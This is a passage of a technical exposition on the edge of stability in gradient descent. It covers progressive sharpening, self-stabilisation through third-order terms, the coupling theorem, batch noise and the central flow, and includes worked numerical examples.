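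For example, if gradient flow on the two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)² starts at a = b = 0.1, the parameters stay equal by symmetry, and their common value s grows from 0.1 to 1. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 3s² − 1 and 1 − s², and the sharpness is the larger of the two. It falls from 0.99 to 0.5 at s² = 0.5, then rises to 2 at the minimum. It falls at first because the residual part of the Hessian shrinks with the error. It later rises because the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part, a² + b², grows from 0.02 to 2. This eigenvalue grows because the parameters must grow to produce an output of 1, and the derivative of the output ab with respect to each parameter is the other parameter.

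### Growing weights

Li, Wang and Li (2022) develop this idea for larger networks in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*. They write the network as a feature extractor followed by an output layer with weight vector A. The gradient of the output with respect to the extractor's parameters is proportional to A, so a longer A tends to make the output more sensitive to the earlier layers. In their experiments on linear networks, tanh networks and a ResNet-18 image classifier, the length of A and the sharpness moved in the same direction at most steps.

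Under gradient flow with squared loss, the length of A obeys a simple equation. If the loss is (1/n) Σ rᵢ², with fᵢ the output on example i and rᵢ its error, then

d‖A‖²/dt = −(4/n) Σᵢ rᵢfᵢ

An output of 0.3 with a target of 1 contributes −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21 to the sum of rᵢfᵢ, which increases the norm of A. The norm therefore grows when the outputs, on balance, have the right sign but fall short of their targets. Li and colleagues prove that the sum stays negative below the threshold if the outputs start at zero and the eigenvectors of JJᵀ stay fixed. Each component of the output vector then grows from zero towards its target without overshooting. The result also holds if the eigenvectors turn slowly.

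This argument assumes that the sharpness follows the norm of A. Li and colleagues prove progressive sharpening for two-layer linear networks without that assumption, if the network is wide enough and the data meet certain conditions. Their theorem covers the rise in sharpness until the error becomes small or the largest eigenvalue of a closely related matrix passes 1/η, which is only half the stability threshold. They also note that the norm and the sharpness do not always move together over longer periods. In the ResNet-18, the norm kept growing while the sharpness oscillated around 2/η, so other layers must matter too.

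*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* predicts how far the sharpness will rise. Its model is a linear network of depth D with one neuron per layer, trained with squared loss on N examples. The key quantity is the dataset difficulty Q, the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a plain linear model fits every label. Suppose the layers start with equal norms. Gradient flow keeps them equal, so at a perfect fit every layer has squared norm Q^(1/D). The output's sensitivity to the first layer is the product of the other D − 1 layers, which gives the main term of the final sharpness:

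Ŝ = (σ₁²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the final sharpness that both contain this term, and on real data the remaining terms are far smaller. The table gives averages over random sets of cat and dog images from CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness, depth 2 | Predicted sharpness, depth 5 |
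|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.4 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

More images are harder to fit, which increases Q and the final sharpness. Depth raises the sharpness when Q is above 1 and lowers it when Q is below 1. These predictions also ranked real networks well, though their scale was wrong. Across random image subsets, the correlation between predicted and measured final sharpness was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network of width 2,048, and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network on pictures of house numbers. The bounds hold only for the one-neuron model when gradient flow reaches zero loss.

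According to *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, gradient flow from small initial weights takes a deep linear network close to the lowest sharpness of any minimum, so the sharpness rises little more than fitting the data requires. In the solvable deep linear model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), the sharpness rises on average from a small initialisation and falls from a large one. Label noise that is stronger in some output directions than in others also raises it, but only under SGD.

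### Curvature in the model and in the loss

Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, asked whether sharpening can occur without a neural network. A model that is linear in its parameters has a constant Jacobian, so with squared loss its sharpness never changes. They studied the next simplest case, models that are quadratic in their parameters.

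With one training example, let z be the error and Q the constant matrix of its second derivatives (not the dataset difficulty, which is also written Q). Under gradient flow, the squared component of the gradient of z along an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue ω changes at the rate −2zω times itself. Squared components grow exponentially when zω is negative and shrink when it is positive. If Q has eigenvalues ω and −ω and the two squared components start equal, their sum follows a hyperbolic cosine and rises throughout. For a model with two parameters, where Q has eigenvalues 1 and −ε with ε small, Agarwala and colleagues prove that gradient descent from suitable starting points, at suitable learning rates, converges to a sharpness slightly below 2/η.

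They also looked at many examples and many parameters, with random errors, Jacobian J and second derivatives. At initialisation, the expected rate of change of the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is zero, but its expected second derivative is positive and grows with the variance of the errors. The curvature therefore tends to start rising even without the structure of a neural network. The theorem covers only the very start of training, and they used simulations for the rest.

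This explanation of the climb is doubtful for real networks. Agarwala and colleagues replaced a small network with its quadratic expansion at initialisation, which matched the early curvature but missed the sharpening. An expansion taken closer to the sharpening phase reproduced the first crossing of the threshold but then drifted away from the real oscillations. The network's second derivatives must therefore change on the way to the edge of stability.

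The loss function can also raise the sharpness on its own. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for a small classifier with logistic loss and certain learning rates and starting points, the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. The pattern of active ReLU units stays the same, so the sensitivity of the outputs does not change. The sharpness rises because the factor p(1 − p) grows as the examples' margins approach zero, where p = 0.5. This is the reverse of the drop in sharpness that cross-entropy causes at the end of training.

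### Conflicting examples

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trace sharpness to particular training examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and, at a given step, picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. These images often formed pairs of groups that shared one striking feature but had different labels, such as planes and other objects against a blue sky. The two groups in a pair had large gradients that pointed in opposite directions.

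One proposed explanation is that early in training, the network cannot yet distinguish birds from planes but can detect sky. Predicting "plane" more often for images with sky lowers the loss, so training amplifies the sky feature. As the feature grows, a small change in how the network uses it causes a large change in the output, which helps one group (planes or birds against sky) and hurts the other. The loss becomes steep on both sides in that direction, so its curvature is high. In support of this, such paired groups had much higher curvature along the Hessian's top eigenvector than random training images did.

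Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that this happens in a two-layer linear network on a simple synthetic dataset, but they do not claim a complete explanation. They identify the groups by eye and do not formally define an opposing signal. Their account does not predict how sharp a given network will become. Conflicting groups appeared even when they trained a small network to fit a smooth curve to evenly spaced points, which have no obvious outliers. The conflict therefore depends on the network's internal features as well as on the data.

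### Is the threshold inevitable?

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes a different route and does not model the network at all. Let d_k be the k-th step of gradient descent and r_k a weighted average of the loss's curvature along that step, in the direction of the step. Since ∇L = −d_k/η, Taylor's theorem gives the exact change in loss:

L(θ_{k+1}) − L(θ_k) = −½‖d_k‖² · (2/η − r_k)

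Adding this up over K steps, with E_K for the sum of all ‖d_k‖², shows that the average of r_k, weighted by ‖d_k‖², is

2/η − 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K))/E_K

If the loss is bounded below, it can fall only by a finite amount, so the last term cannot stay large if E_K keeps growing. Some steps must therefore have curvature r_k close to or above 2/η. The sharpness is at least r_k at some point along each step, so it must also come close to 2/η or exceed it. The theorem does not assume that training starts near the edge of stability, and it holds for every loss that is bounded below and has continuous second derivatives. In Litman's runs on a small network at four learning rates, the weighted average converged to 2/η within 4,000 steps.

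The theorem's weak point is its condition that E_K, the sum of squared step lengths, keeps growing. On a one-parameter quadratic with curvature a < 2/η, the steps shrink so fast that the formula gives exactly a in the limit of many steps, and the sharpness does not increase. More generally, if the curvature along the steps stays below some value s < 2/η, the same identity implies that E_K stays below 2(L(θ₀) − L_min)/(2/η − s), where L_min is a lower bound on the loss. The theorem thus shows that the curvature along the steps must reach 2/η if E_K grows without limit, but not why E_K would do so when a neural network is trained. Litman also notes that the theorem does not predict how long the curvature stays near 2/η or how the loss falls during that time.

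## How oscillation pushes sharpness back down

On a quadratic loss, an oscillation that starts when the sharpness exceeds 2/η grows forever. In neural networks it grows for a while, then the sharpness falls below 2/η and the oscillation dies away. Damian and colleagues traced this to the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. When the oscillation is large, this term makes it lower the sharpness. They call this feedback self-stabilisation.

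### The term that a quadratic leaves out

At the edge of stability the iterate bounces between the two walls of a valley. Let θ̄ be a point on the valley floor, u the top eigenvector there and x the signed distance of the iterate from θ̄ along u. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, expand the gradient at the iterate as

∇L(θ̄ + xu) = ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + O(x³)

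where S and ∇S are the sharpness and its gradient at θ̄. The term xSu appears because Hu = Su, and it sends the iterate back and forth across the valley. The term ½x²∇S is missing from a quadratic model. A gradient descent step subtracts η times the whole expression, so it also takes a step down the gradient of the sharpness, with learning rate ½ηx².

The sign of x flips at every step, so the xSu terms largely cancel over two steps, while the ½x²∇S terms don't depend on the sign of x and add up.

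The two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)² gives a numerical example. At the minimum (2, 0.5), the loss gradient is zero, the top eigenvector is (0.243, 0.970) and the sharpness gradient ∇S is (4.24, 1.94). At the two points 0.1 away along the top eigenvector, the loss gradients are (0.1245, 0.4221) and (−0.0821, −0.4026). Their average is (0.0212, 0.0097), which matches ½ × 0.1² × ∇S to four decimal places. Stepping against this average gradient moves the run towards smaller a, where the minima are flatter.

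### Why the third derivative gives the gradient of sharpness

The expansion relies on an identity: when the top eigenvalue is unique,

∇S(θ) = ∇³L(θ)(u, u)

The right-hand side is the vector whose k-th entry is the sum of uᵢuⱼ · ∂³L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ∂θₖ over all i and j. To prove the identity, write S = uᵀHu, let θ move at unit speed in some direction w, and mark rates of change with a dot. The product rule gives

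Ṡ = 2u̇ᵀHu + uᵀḢu

Since Hu = Su, the first term equals 2S(u̇ · u). The length of u stays at 1, so u̇ is perpendicular to u and this term is zero. That leaves uᵀḢu, where Ḣ is the third derivative of L applied to w. This gives the identity ∇S · w = ∇³L(u, u, w) for every direction w.

The proof needs an eigenvector that varies smoothly with θ, and a tie for the largest eigenvalue can break that. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are c + s and c − s, where s is a coordinate in parameter space. The larger is c + |s|, which has a kink at s = 0, so ∇S does not exist there. Near a tie, u may also turn quickly. Damian and colleagues bound its turning speed by the size of the third derivative divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, and this bound grows without limit as the gap closes.

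### Two variables that control each other

To turn the extra term into a prediction, Damian and colleagues expand the loss around a fixed point θ* with sharpness exactly 2/η, where the slope along u is zero. They take all derivatives at θ* and define

α = −∇L · ∇S and β = ‖∇S‖²

The number α is the rate of progressive sharpening under gradient flow, which they assume is positive. The number β measures how strongly a push along −∇S lowers the sharpness. Two variables then describe the state of a run:

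x = u · (θ − θ*) and y = ∇S · (θ − θ*)

Here x is the displacement across the valley. To first order, the sharpness at θ is 2/η + y, so y is its excess over the threshold 2/η. The simplest version also has two assumptions, that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that the loss has no curvature along ∇L or ∇S.

For x, write the displacement as xu + w, with w perpendicular to u. The Hessian contributes (2/η)x to the slope along u. The third-order term contributes x∇³L(u, u, w), which equals x(∇S · w) by the identity, and so xy. The total slope is (2/η + y)x, as on a quadratic with sharpness 2/η + y. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

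x′ = x − η(2/η + y)x = −(1 + ηy)x

For y, take the product of ∇S with the step. The term −η∇L contributes −η∇L · ∇S = ηα. The term −½ηx²∇S contributes −½ηx²‖∇S‖² = −½ηβx². Adding them gives

y′ = y + η(α − βx²/2)

The sharpness rises when |x| is below √(2α/β), which Damian and colleagues call δ, and falls when |x| is above it. The oscillation grows when the sharpness is above the threshold and shrinks when it is below.

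### One cycle in numbers

With η = 0.1 and α = β = 1, the threshold is 20 and the balance point is √2, about 1.41. A step from (x, y) = (0.5, 0) changes y by 0.1 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.0875, so the sharpness rises, while a step from (2, 0) changes y by 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1, so the sharpness falls.

Damian and colleagues give a small loss function for which the two updates hold exactly. With these values it is

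L(x, y, z) = (20 + y)x²/2 − y − z

The parameter z stands for all the directions in which training can still make progress, and it grows by 0.1 at every step. The table shows gradient descent starting from x = 0.5, y = 0, z = 0. This loss has no lower limit, so it can become negative.

| Step | Size of oscillation, \|x\| | Sharpness, 20 + y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.00 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 20.84 | 3.7 |
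| 17 | 1.45 | 21.20 | 19.4 |
| 26 | 2.97 | 19.73 | 84.8 |
| 33 | 1.32 | 18.37 | 14.4 |
| 53 | 0.18 | 20.05 | −5.0 |

Damian and colleagues divide such a cycle into four stages. In the first, progressive sharpening, the oscillation is too small to have much effect and the sharpness rises by almost ηα = 0.1 per step. In the second, the blow-up, the sharpness is above 20 and each step multiplies |x| by 1 + 0.1y, so |x| grows slowly at first and then by up to 12% per step.

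At step 17, |x| passes the balance point of 1.41 and self-stabilisation begins. The sharpness starts to fall, but it is still above the threshold of 20, so the oscillation keeps growing until step 26. By then the sharpness is below 20 and the oscillation starts to shrink, which is the return to stability. The sharpness keeps falling until step 33 because |x| is still above 1.41, then climbs back to 20 by step 53. Meanwhile, the loss has spiked to about 85 and ended lower than it started.

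The sharpness column shows the linear estimate 20 + y. The true top eigenvalue is larger by about x²/20, because the Hessian also has an off-diagonal entry x. The difference is 0.01 at the start and 0.44 at step 26.

The measured sharpness of a network often follows a sawtooth pattern, climbing slowly and then dropping suddenly. In their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues explain that this happens because oscillation lowers sharpness at a rate proportional to x², where x is the size of the oscillation. A small oscillation has almost no effect on the sharpness, but one twice as large lowers it four times as fast.

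### Closed loops

The sign of x flips at every step, but |x| and y change only slightly, by amounts proportional to η. Damian and colleagues therefore approximate them by a differential equation in which one step takes time η:

X′ = XY and Y′ = α − βX²/2

The prime denotes the time derivative, X is |x| and Y is y. The only resting point with X > 0 is (δ, 0). The paper compares the equation to the predator–prey models of ecology, in which two populations hold each other in check.

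The following quantity stays constant along every solution:

g = h(βX²/(2α)) + Y²/α, where h(z) = z − log z − 1

Let z = βX²/(2α). Then z′ = 2zY, so the first term of g changes at the rate (1 − 1/z) × 2zY = 2(z − 1)Y. Since Y′ = α(1 − z), the second term changes at the rate 2Y(1 − z). The two rates cancel, so g stays constant. The function h is zero at z = 1 and grows without limit as z approaches zero or infinity, so a solution with g above zero follows a closed loop around the resting point.

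With α = β = 1, starting at X = 0.5 and Y = 0 gives g of about 1.20. On that loop the sharpness stays within 1.10 of the threshold and X never exceeds 2.62. If X starts at 0.01 instead, the sharpness moves up to 2.98 from the threshold and X reaches 4.98, because a smaller initial oscillation takes longer to grow to the balance point and the sharpness keeps rising in the meantime. In general, the sharpness moves away from the threshold by at most order √(α log(δ/X(0))). Because a tiny x strongly affects what happens later, Damian and colleagues switched to 64-bit arithmetic in their experiments as soon as a run became unstable.

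Near the resting point, the equation reduces to a harmonic oscillator with period 2π/√(2α), so a small cycle takes about 4.4/(η√α) steps, or 44 steps in the example. These cycles of self-stabilisation are slower than the sign flips, which happen at every step, and faster than the drift of the centre of the oscillation. Regis and Chewi (2026) distinguish these three timescales in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. Averaging over the flips and the cycles gives an equation for the drift alone.

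### Why the loops shrink in real networks

The run in the table did not follow a closed loop. It started with |x| = 0.50 and returned to the threshold with |x| = 0.18, so its next loop will be larger. g also grew from 1.20 to 3.15. In neural networks, the fluctuations usually shrink as long as only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. The differential equation does not predict either the growth or the shrinkage.

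Berthier (2026) calculated the drift in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*. He writes the loss as a valley plus a small multiple, ε₀, of a second function that supplies the slope along the valley floor. If ε₀ is a hundred times smaller, the slow drift takes a hundred times as many steps and a cycle of self-stabilisation takes ten times as many. He expands gradient descent in powers of √ε₀ and matches terms of the same order. He does not prove that the expansion converges, and he describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

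In his simplest example the valley is ½(y + ζx)x², where the sharpness at the bottom is y and the number ζ makes one wall steeper than the other. The expansion recovers the equation of Damian and colleagues, with a conserved energy E that is g/2 plus a constant. On the slow timescale this energy changes at the rate

η²(2 − 9ζ²) × (average of y₁² over one cycle)

where y₁ is the excess sharpness divided by √ε₀. With symmetric walls, ζ = 0, the energy grows, as it did in the table. If ζ² exceeds 2/9, the loops shrink towards the balance point. In Berthier's simulations the measured energy followed this formula.

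Unequal walls can therefore make the cycles die out, but he calculated the drift only for this example. He calls it an open problem why neural network losses dissipate the energy so regularly. He also found that in a small network, the fluctuations stopped shrinking once a second eigenvalue reached the threshold.

### The coupling theorem

The derivation with a fixed point θ* is informal, and α, β and u all change over a long run. Damian and colleagues therefore prove their theorem relative to a moving reference, which they call the constrained trajectory θ†. Each step of this trajectory is an ordinary gradient step followed by a move to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the slope along u is zero. Progressive sharpening would otherwise push the sharpness past this limit at each step, so it stays at exactly 2/η. To leading order, each full step is a gradient step with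 its components along u and ∇S removed.

They then predict the displacement of gradient descent from this path. The update for x keeps its form, and y becomes a sum over all earlier steps:

y at step t + 1 = η Σₛ β_{s→t} (δₛ² − xₛ²)/2, for s from 0 to t

The coefficient β_{s→t} measures how much a push from the oscillation at step s still matters at step t + 1. In the simple version, ∇S lies in a flat direction, so an old push keeps its full effect and every coefficient equals β. In a real network, the curvature along ∇S changes the displacement from a push at every later step.

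The errors depend on the unitless number ε = η√α, which is 0.1 in the example. The theorem covers on the order of 1/ε steps, provided the predicted |x| never falls below a fixed fraction of δ. In the table, x and y are the predicted values at the given step, and v is the full predicted displacement, whose component along u is x.

| Quantity | Prediction | Error at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(θ†) + x²/η | εδ²/η |
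| Sharpness | 2/η + y + (∇S · u)x | ε²/η |
| Parameters | θ† + v | εδ |

The loss term is the extra loss from moving a distance x in a direction with curvature 2/η, since ½ × (2/η) × x² = x²/η. The term (∇S · u)x changes sign at every step, so the sharpness at the iterates alternates between two values even when y hardly changes. Damian and colleagues therefore plot averages over two steps. In each row the error is smaller by a factor of ε than the typical fluctuation, which is δ²/η for the loss, ε/η for the sharpness and δ for the parameters.

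The proof compares the prediction with gradient descent over pairs of steps. In a single step, the part of ∇S along u causes an error of order εδ in that direction. The next step mostly cancels this error because x has changed sign, leaving an error of order ε²δ after two steps. Each later step amplifies an existing error by a factor of at most 1 + O(ε), so the amplification stays bounded over 1/ε steps and the accumulated error is of order εδ.

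A run of this length is short. A small cycle takes about 4.4/ε steps, so the theorem covers only a fixed number of cycles, or part of one, however small ε is.

### Assumptions and experiments

The theorem relies on four main conditions on the loss along the constrained trajectory:

- The loss gradient and the sharpness gradient point clearly against each other, so α is not just positive but a fixed fraction of its largest possible size. The part of ∇S perpendicular to u must also be comparable to the largest third derivative, ρ₃.
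- Only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. The second-largest stays below c/η for some constant c < 2.
- The third derivative changes slowly. The rate at which it changes, ρ₄, is at most of order ηρ₃², which bounds the fourth-order terms.
- Curvature and third derivatives are small in directions other than u. This includes the most negative eigenvalue, which must be at most of order ε relative to the sharpness.

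Damian and colleagues measured the relevant quantities along the constrained trajectory for several networks and losses. Their main test of the predictions followed the set-up of Cohen and colleagues, with a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and added a two-layer Transformer trained on SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative. All three networks were trained with squared loss. Once a run became unstable, Damian and colleagues tracked gradient descent, gradient flow, the constrained trajectory and the predicted displacement side by side.

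The predictions closely tracked the measured loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained trajectory. Gradient descent stayed close to the constrained trajectory, while its distance from gradient flow grew steadily. After a few cycles, |x| settled at the predicted balance point δ. This agreement is a strong test of the theory because δ depends only on α and β, which come from derivatives on the constrained trajectory.

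However, the test covers only the phase with one eigenvalue at the threshold. Each run was stopped when the second-largest eigenvalue reached 1.9/η, which guaranteed that condition. This phase can be short. In an image Transformer run in the paper on central flows, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The other conditions concern orders of magnitude with unspecified constants, so a measurement can make them plausible but cannot verify them exactly.

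### When fourth-order terms matter

The bound on the fourth derivative failed in some of their experiments, mostly with logistic loss and for a ResNet-18. To deal with this, Damian and colleagues measure the shape of the valley along u directly. They define

F(x) = L(θ† + xu) − L(θ†) − x²/η

which is the difference between the true loss and a parabola with curvature 2/η. The update for x gains a term:

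x′ = −(1 + ηy)x − ηF′(x)

The update for y is unchanged, so the oscillation still settles at |x| = δ whatever the shape of the valley. The shape does change the sharpness at which it settles. For a steady oscillation, x′ must equal −x, which gives y = −F′(δ)/δ. The curvature at the iterate also differs from that on the constrained trajectory by F″(δ), so the sharpness settles at

2/η − F′(δ)/δ + F″(δ)

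If the walls flatten out, with F(x) = −cx⁴/24 and c > 0, the two corrections are cδ²/6 and −cδ²/2, and the sharpness settles cδ²/3 below the threshold. If the walls steepen instead, the sign changes and the sharpness settles above the threshold. In the experiments, the walls were usually flatter than a parabola when a run first became unstable and steeper than a parabola later. The later steepening explains why the sharpness hovers slightly above 2/η with cross-entropy loss, which the original equations do not predict.

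These generalised equations matched gradient descent in every setting tested, with both squared loss and cross-entropy. But the theorem does not cover them, and they predict less from first principles because they take the measured function F as an input.

### Noise from small batches

According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, the noise in mini-batch gradients makes the same feedback hold the sharpness below 2/η. Let ζₜ be the component of this noise along u at step t, with variance σ². The update for x becomes

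x′ = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζₜ

The noise adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step. For this average to stay constant, the factor 1 + ηy must shrink the oscillation a little, which requires y < 0. If x and y vary independently, the balance condition is approximately −2ηy × (average of x²) = η²σ². The update for y still requires the average of x² to be 2α/β, so the average sharpness is

2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

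With η = 0.1, α = β = 1 and σ² = 4, the sharpness settles 0.1 below the threshold. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the variance and therefore the gap. With the full training set, there is no noise and so no gap. The formula agreed with measurements on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 at various batch sizes.

Treating x and y as independent is an approximation. The paper also proves a version of the coupling theorem for SGD. This version requires the noise to be small compared with the oscillation and, like the original, covers only about 1/ε steps.

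### Limits of the theory

Damian and colleagues' theorem couples gradient descent to the constrained trajectory only for a limited time, so it does not prove convergence. Repeating the argument from the new position would require showing that the conditions still hold there. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so which losses and learning rates lead to self-stabilisation remains open. They do not treat the case of several eigenvalues at the threshold, but Berthier has since derived equations for it by his formal method.

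The theory also covers training only after the sharpness has reached the threshold. Litman criticizes several such results because they establish that sharpness is regulated near the edge but do not explain what drives a run there from an arbitrary starting point.

Requiring the slope along u to be zero on the constrained trajectory also rules out some models, as Cohen and colleagues note in the paper on central flows. Their derivation drops this requirement but is not rigorous.

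Self-stabilisation can also fail. Berthier removed the slope across the valley from his example, so nothing disturbed x while the sharpness was below the threshold, and the oscillation shrank exponentially. By the time the sharpness crossed the threshold, x was so small that it took a long time to grow back, and the sharpness meanwhile rose far above 2/η. The rebound was so violent that the run diverged. He conjectures that some disturbance across the valley, such as a slope, noise or rounding error, is necessary for the mechanism to work well.

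A run can also diverge if its sharpness starts far above the threshold, because the oscillation may grow too fast for the sharpness to come down in time. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why learning-rate warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, allows larger final rates. Each small increase puts the sharpness only slightly above the new threshold, and self-stabilisation can bring it down before the next increase.

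## Gradient descent as loss minimisation under a sharpness limit

The cycles of self-stabilisation are hard to predict step by step, and they often become chaotic when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. The path a run takes over thousands of steps is much easier to calculate. Cohen and colleagues average out the oscillations and derive a differential equation for the averaged path, called the central flow. It is gradient flow confined to the stable region, the set of parameters whose sharpness is at most 2/η.

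### Averaging the update

Let θ̄ be the average of the iterates over a stretch of training long enough to smooth out the cycles, and write each iterate as θ̄ + xu, where u is the top eigenvector at θ̄. The gradient at the iterate is then approximately

∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

as in the account of self-stabilisation. Averaging leaves only the first and last terms, because x keeps changing sign. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged iterate follows

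dθ̄/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where one step of gradient descent takes time η. This assumes that x changes much faster than u and θ̄.

The equation describes gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, but σ² is still unknown. Cohen and colleagues determine it from an observation: in neural networks the sharpness rises to 2/η and stays around that value. By the chain rule, the sharpness along the averaged path changes at the rate

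dS/dt = −∇L · ∇S − ½σ²‖∇S‖²

The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is the effect of the oscillation. They cancel at exactly one value of σ²:

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖²

This variance equals 2α/β in the notation of Damian and colleagues, which is the square of δ, the balance point of their cycles. If gradient flow alone would lower the sharpness, the formula gives a negative number. A variance cannot be negative, so in that case σ² is zero and the run leaves the edge of stability.

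The three-parameter loss (20 + y)x²/2 − y − z from the earlier one-cycle example gives a simple check of the central flow at η = 0.1. On the valley floor at the threshold, ∇L = (0, −1, −1) and ∇S = (0, 1, 0), so σ² = 2. The penalty term is (0, 1, 0), which cancels the push towards larger y, so under the central flow y stays at 0 while z grows by 0.1 per step. In the actual run, y rose by only 0.05 over 53 steps. Each step adds 0.1 × (1 − x²/2) to y, so x² must have averaged 1.98, close to the predicted 2.

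### Removing the direction that raises sharpness

With this value of σ², the penalty term ½σ²∇S is minus the component of ∇L along ∇S. The central flow therefore simplifies to

dθ̄/dt = −(I − ∇S∇Sᵀ/‖∇S‖²)∇L

The matrix in brackets removes the component along ∇S from any vector it multiplies. The flow is therefore gradient flow on the loss without the part of the movement that would change the sharpness.

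Infinitely many flows would keep the sharpness at 2/η, and the central flow is the one whose velocity is closest to −∇L in Euclidean distance. Cohen and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this in advance, so they derive the penalty first and then derive the projection from it. The resulting flow is close to the constrained trajectory in the coupling theorem of Damian and colleagues.

### Several eigenvalues at the threshold

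Once a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold, gradient descent oscillates in a space of two or more dimensions, and a single variance no longer describes the oscillation. Let d be the displacement of an iterate from θ̄, and let Σ be its covariance matrix, the average of ddᵀ. The same averaging gives

dθ̄/dt = −(∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩)

where ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of all products HᵢⱼΣᵢⱼ and the gradient treats Σ as constant. With a single direction, Σ = σ²uuᵀ and ⟨H, Σ⟩ = σ²uᵀHu, which brings back the earlier penalty.

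Three conditions determine Σ:

- No Hessian eigenvalue may rise above 2/η.
- The oscillation lies entirely within the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue equals 2/η.
- Σ is positive semidefinite, meaning that the variance is at least zero in every direction.

Σ = 0 satisfies these conditions at any single moment in the stable region, so to determine Σ, the conditions must also hold a moment later. Because the Hessian's rate of change depends linearly on Σ, this requirement becomes a solvable problem called a semidefinite complementarity problem. Its solution is unique if a certain operator built from third derivatives has full rank, which it did in all of Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

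A loss adapted from an example by Berthier can be solved by hand:

½(y₁x₁² + √2·y₃x₁x₂ + y₂x₂²) − 2y₁ − y₂ − y₃

At x₁ = x₂ = y₃ = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 2/η, both eigenvalues in the x directions are at the threshold. Gradient flow would raise y₁, y₂ and y₃ at rates 2, 1 and 1. The penalty lowers them at rates ½Σ₁₁, ½Σ₂₂ and Σ₁₂/√2. These rates cancel when Σ₁₁ = 4, Σ₂₂ = 2 and Σ₁₂ = √2.

If we drop the term −y₃ and change −y₂ to +y₂, gradient flow lowers y₂. Holding the second eigenvalue at the threshold would then need a variance of −2, which the third condition rules out. So Σ₂₂ is zero, and the second eigenvalue falls below the threshold while the first stays at it.

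The balanced covariance in the first version also explains why fluctuations persist once a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold. A steady oscillation between d and −d has covariance ddᵀ, whose determinant is zero. The balanced matrix has determinant 4 × 2 − 2 = 6, so no steady oscillation can produce it. The oscillation has to keep changing direction and size so that its average covariance equals the balanced matrix. Berthier shows that this is typical with two or more eigenvalues at the threshold. With one, a steady oscillation is possible, and the cycles can shrink towards it.

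The projection also carries over to several eigenvalues. The tangent cone at a point is the set of directions in which the parameters can move without leaving the stable region, to first order. The central flow follows the vector in this cone closest to −∇L. Inside the stable region every direction is allowed, so the central flow is plain gradient flow. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the allowed directions are those that do not raise the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues compare the motion to an object that touches a boundary and slides along it.

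### What happens to the loss

Let v be the velocity of the central flow, the projection of −∇L onto the tangent cone. For a projection onto a convex cone, −∇L · v = ‖v‖², so the chain rule gives

dL/dt = ∇L · v = −‖v‖²

The loss along the averaged path therefore never rises. It also never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point, because v is at most as long as ∇L. In the three-parameter example, the central flow lowers the loss by 0.1 per step and gradient flow lowers it by 0.2, because gradient flow can also lower the loss by moving in directions that raise the sharpness.

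The loss that gradient descent reports is higher, because the iterates sit on the walls of the valley and the averaged path runs near the floor. To second order, oscillation adds ½⟨H, Σ⟩ on average. Every oscillating direction has curvature 2/η, so the average observed loss is

L(θ̄) + tr(Σ)/η

where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the oscillation. In the example this adds 2/0.1 = 20 to the loss. The spikes in a training curve come from fluctuations in the oscillation, on top of a loss that falls steadily. Cohen and colleagues suggest that L(θ̄) resembles the loss after averaging recent parameters or lowering the learning rate.

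Oscillation has an even larger effect on the gradient. The average of ‖∇L‖² over the iterates is ‖∇L(θ̄)‖² + (4/η²)tr(Σ), which is 2 + 800 in the example. Nearly all of the gradient points across the valley, and this component cancels out over time.

The central flow separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger η moves training further along its path per step, and it also shrinks the stable region, which changes the path. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, larger learning rates usually lowered the loss faster overall, as long as training did not diverge.

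### A limit, not a target

The word "penalty" can mislead here, because the weight σ² on sharpness varies. It is zero whenever the sharpness is below 2/η, and at the threshold it is just large enough to stop the sharpness rising further. The central flow therefore caps the sharpness without minimising it.

The two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)² shows the difference. Under gradient flow, a² − b² stays constant, so a run from (2.1, 0.1) ends at a minimum with sharpness about 4.8. At η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and gradient descent ends at almost the same minimum. Other minima are flatter, with sharpness as low as 2, but the central flow has no term that pushes towards them while the sharpness is below the threshold.

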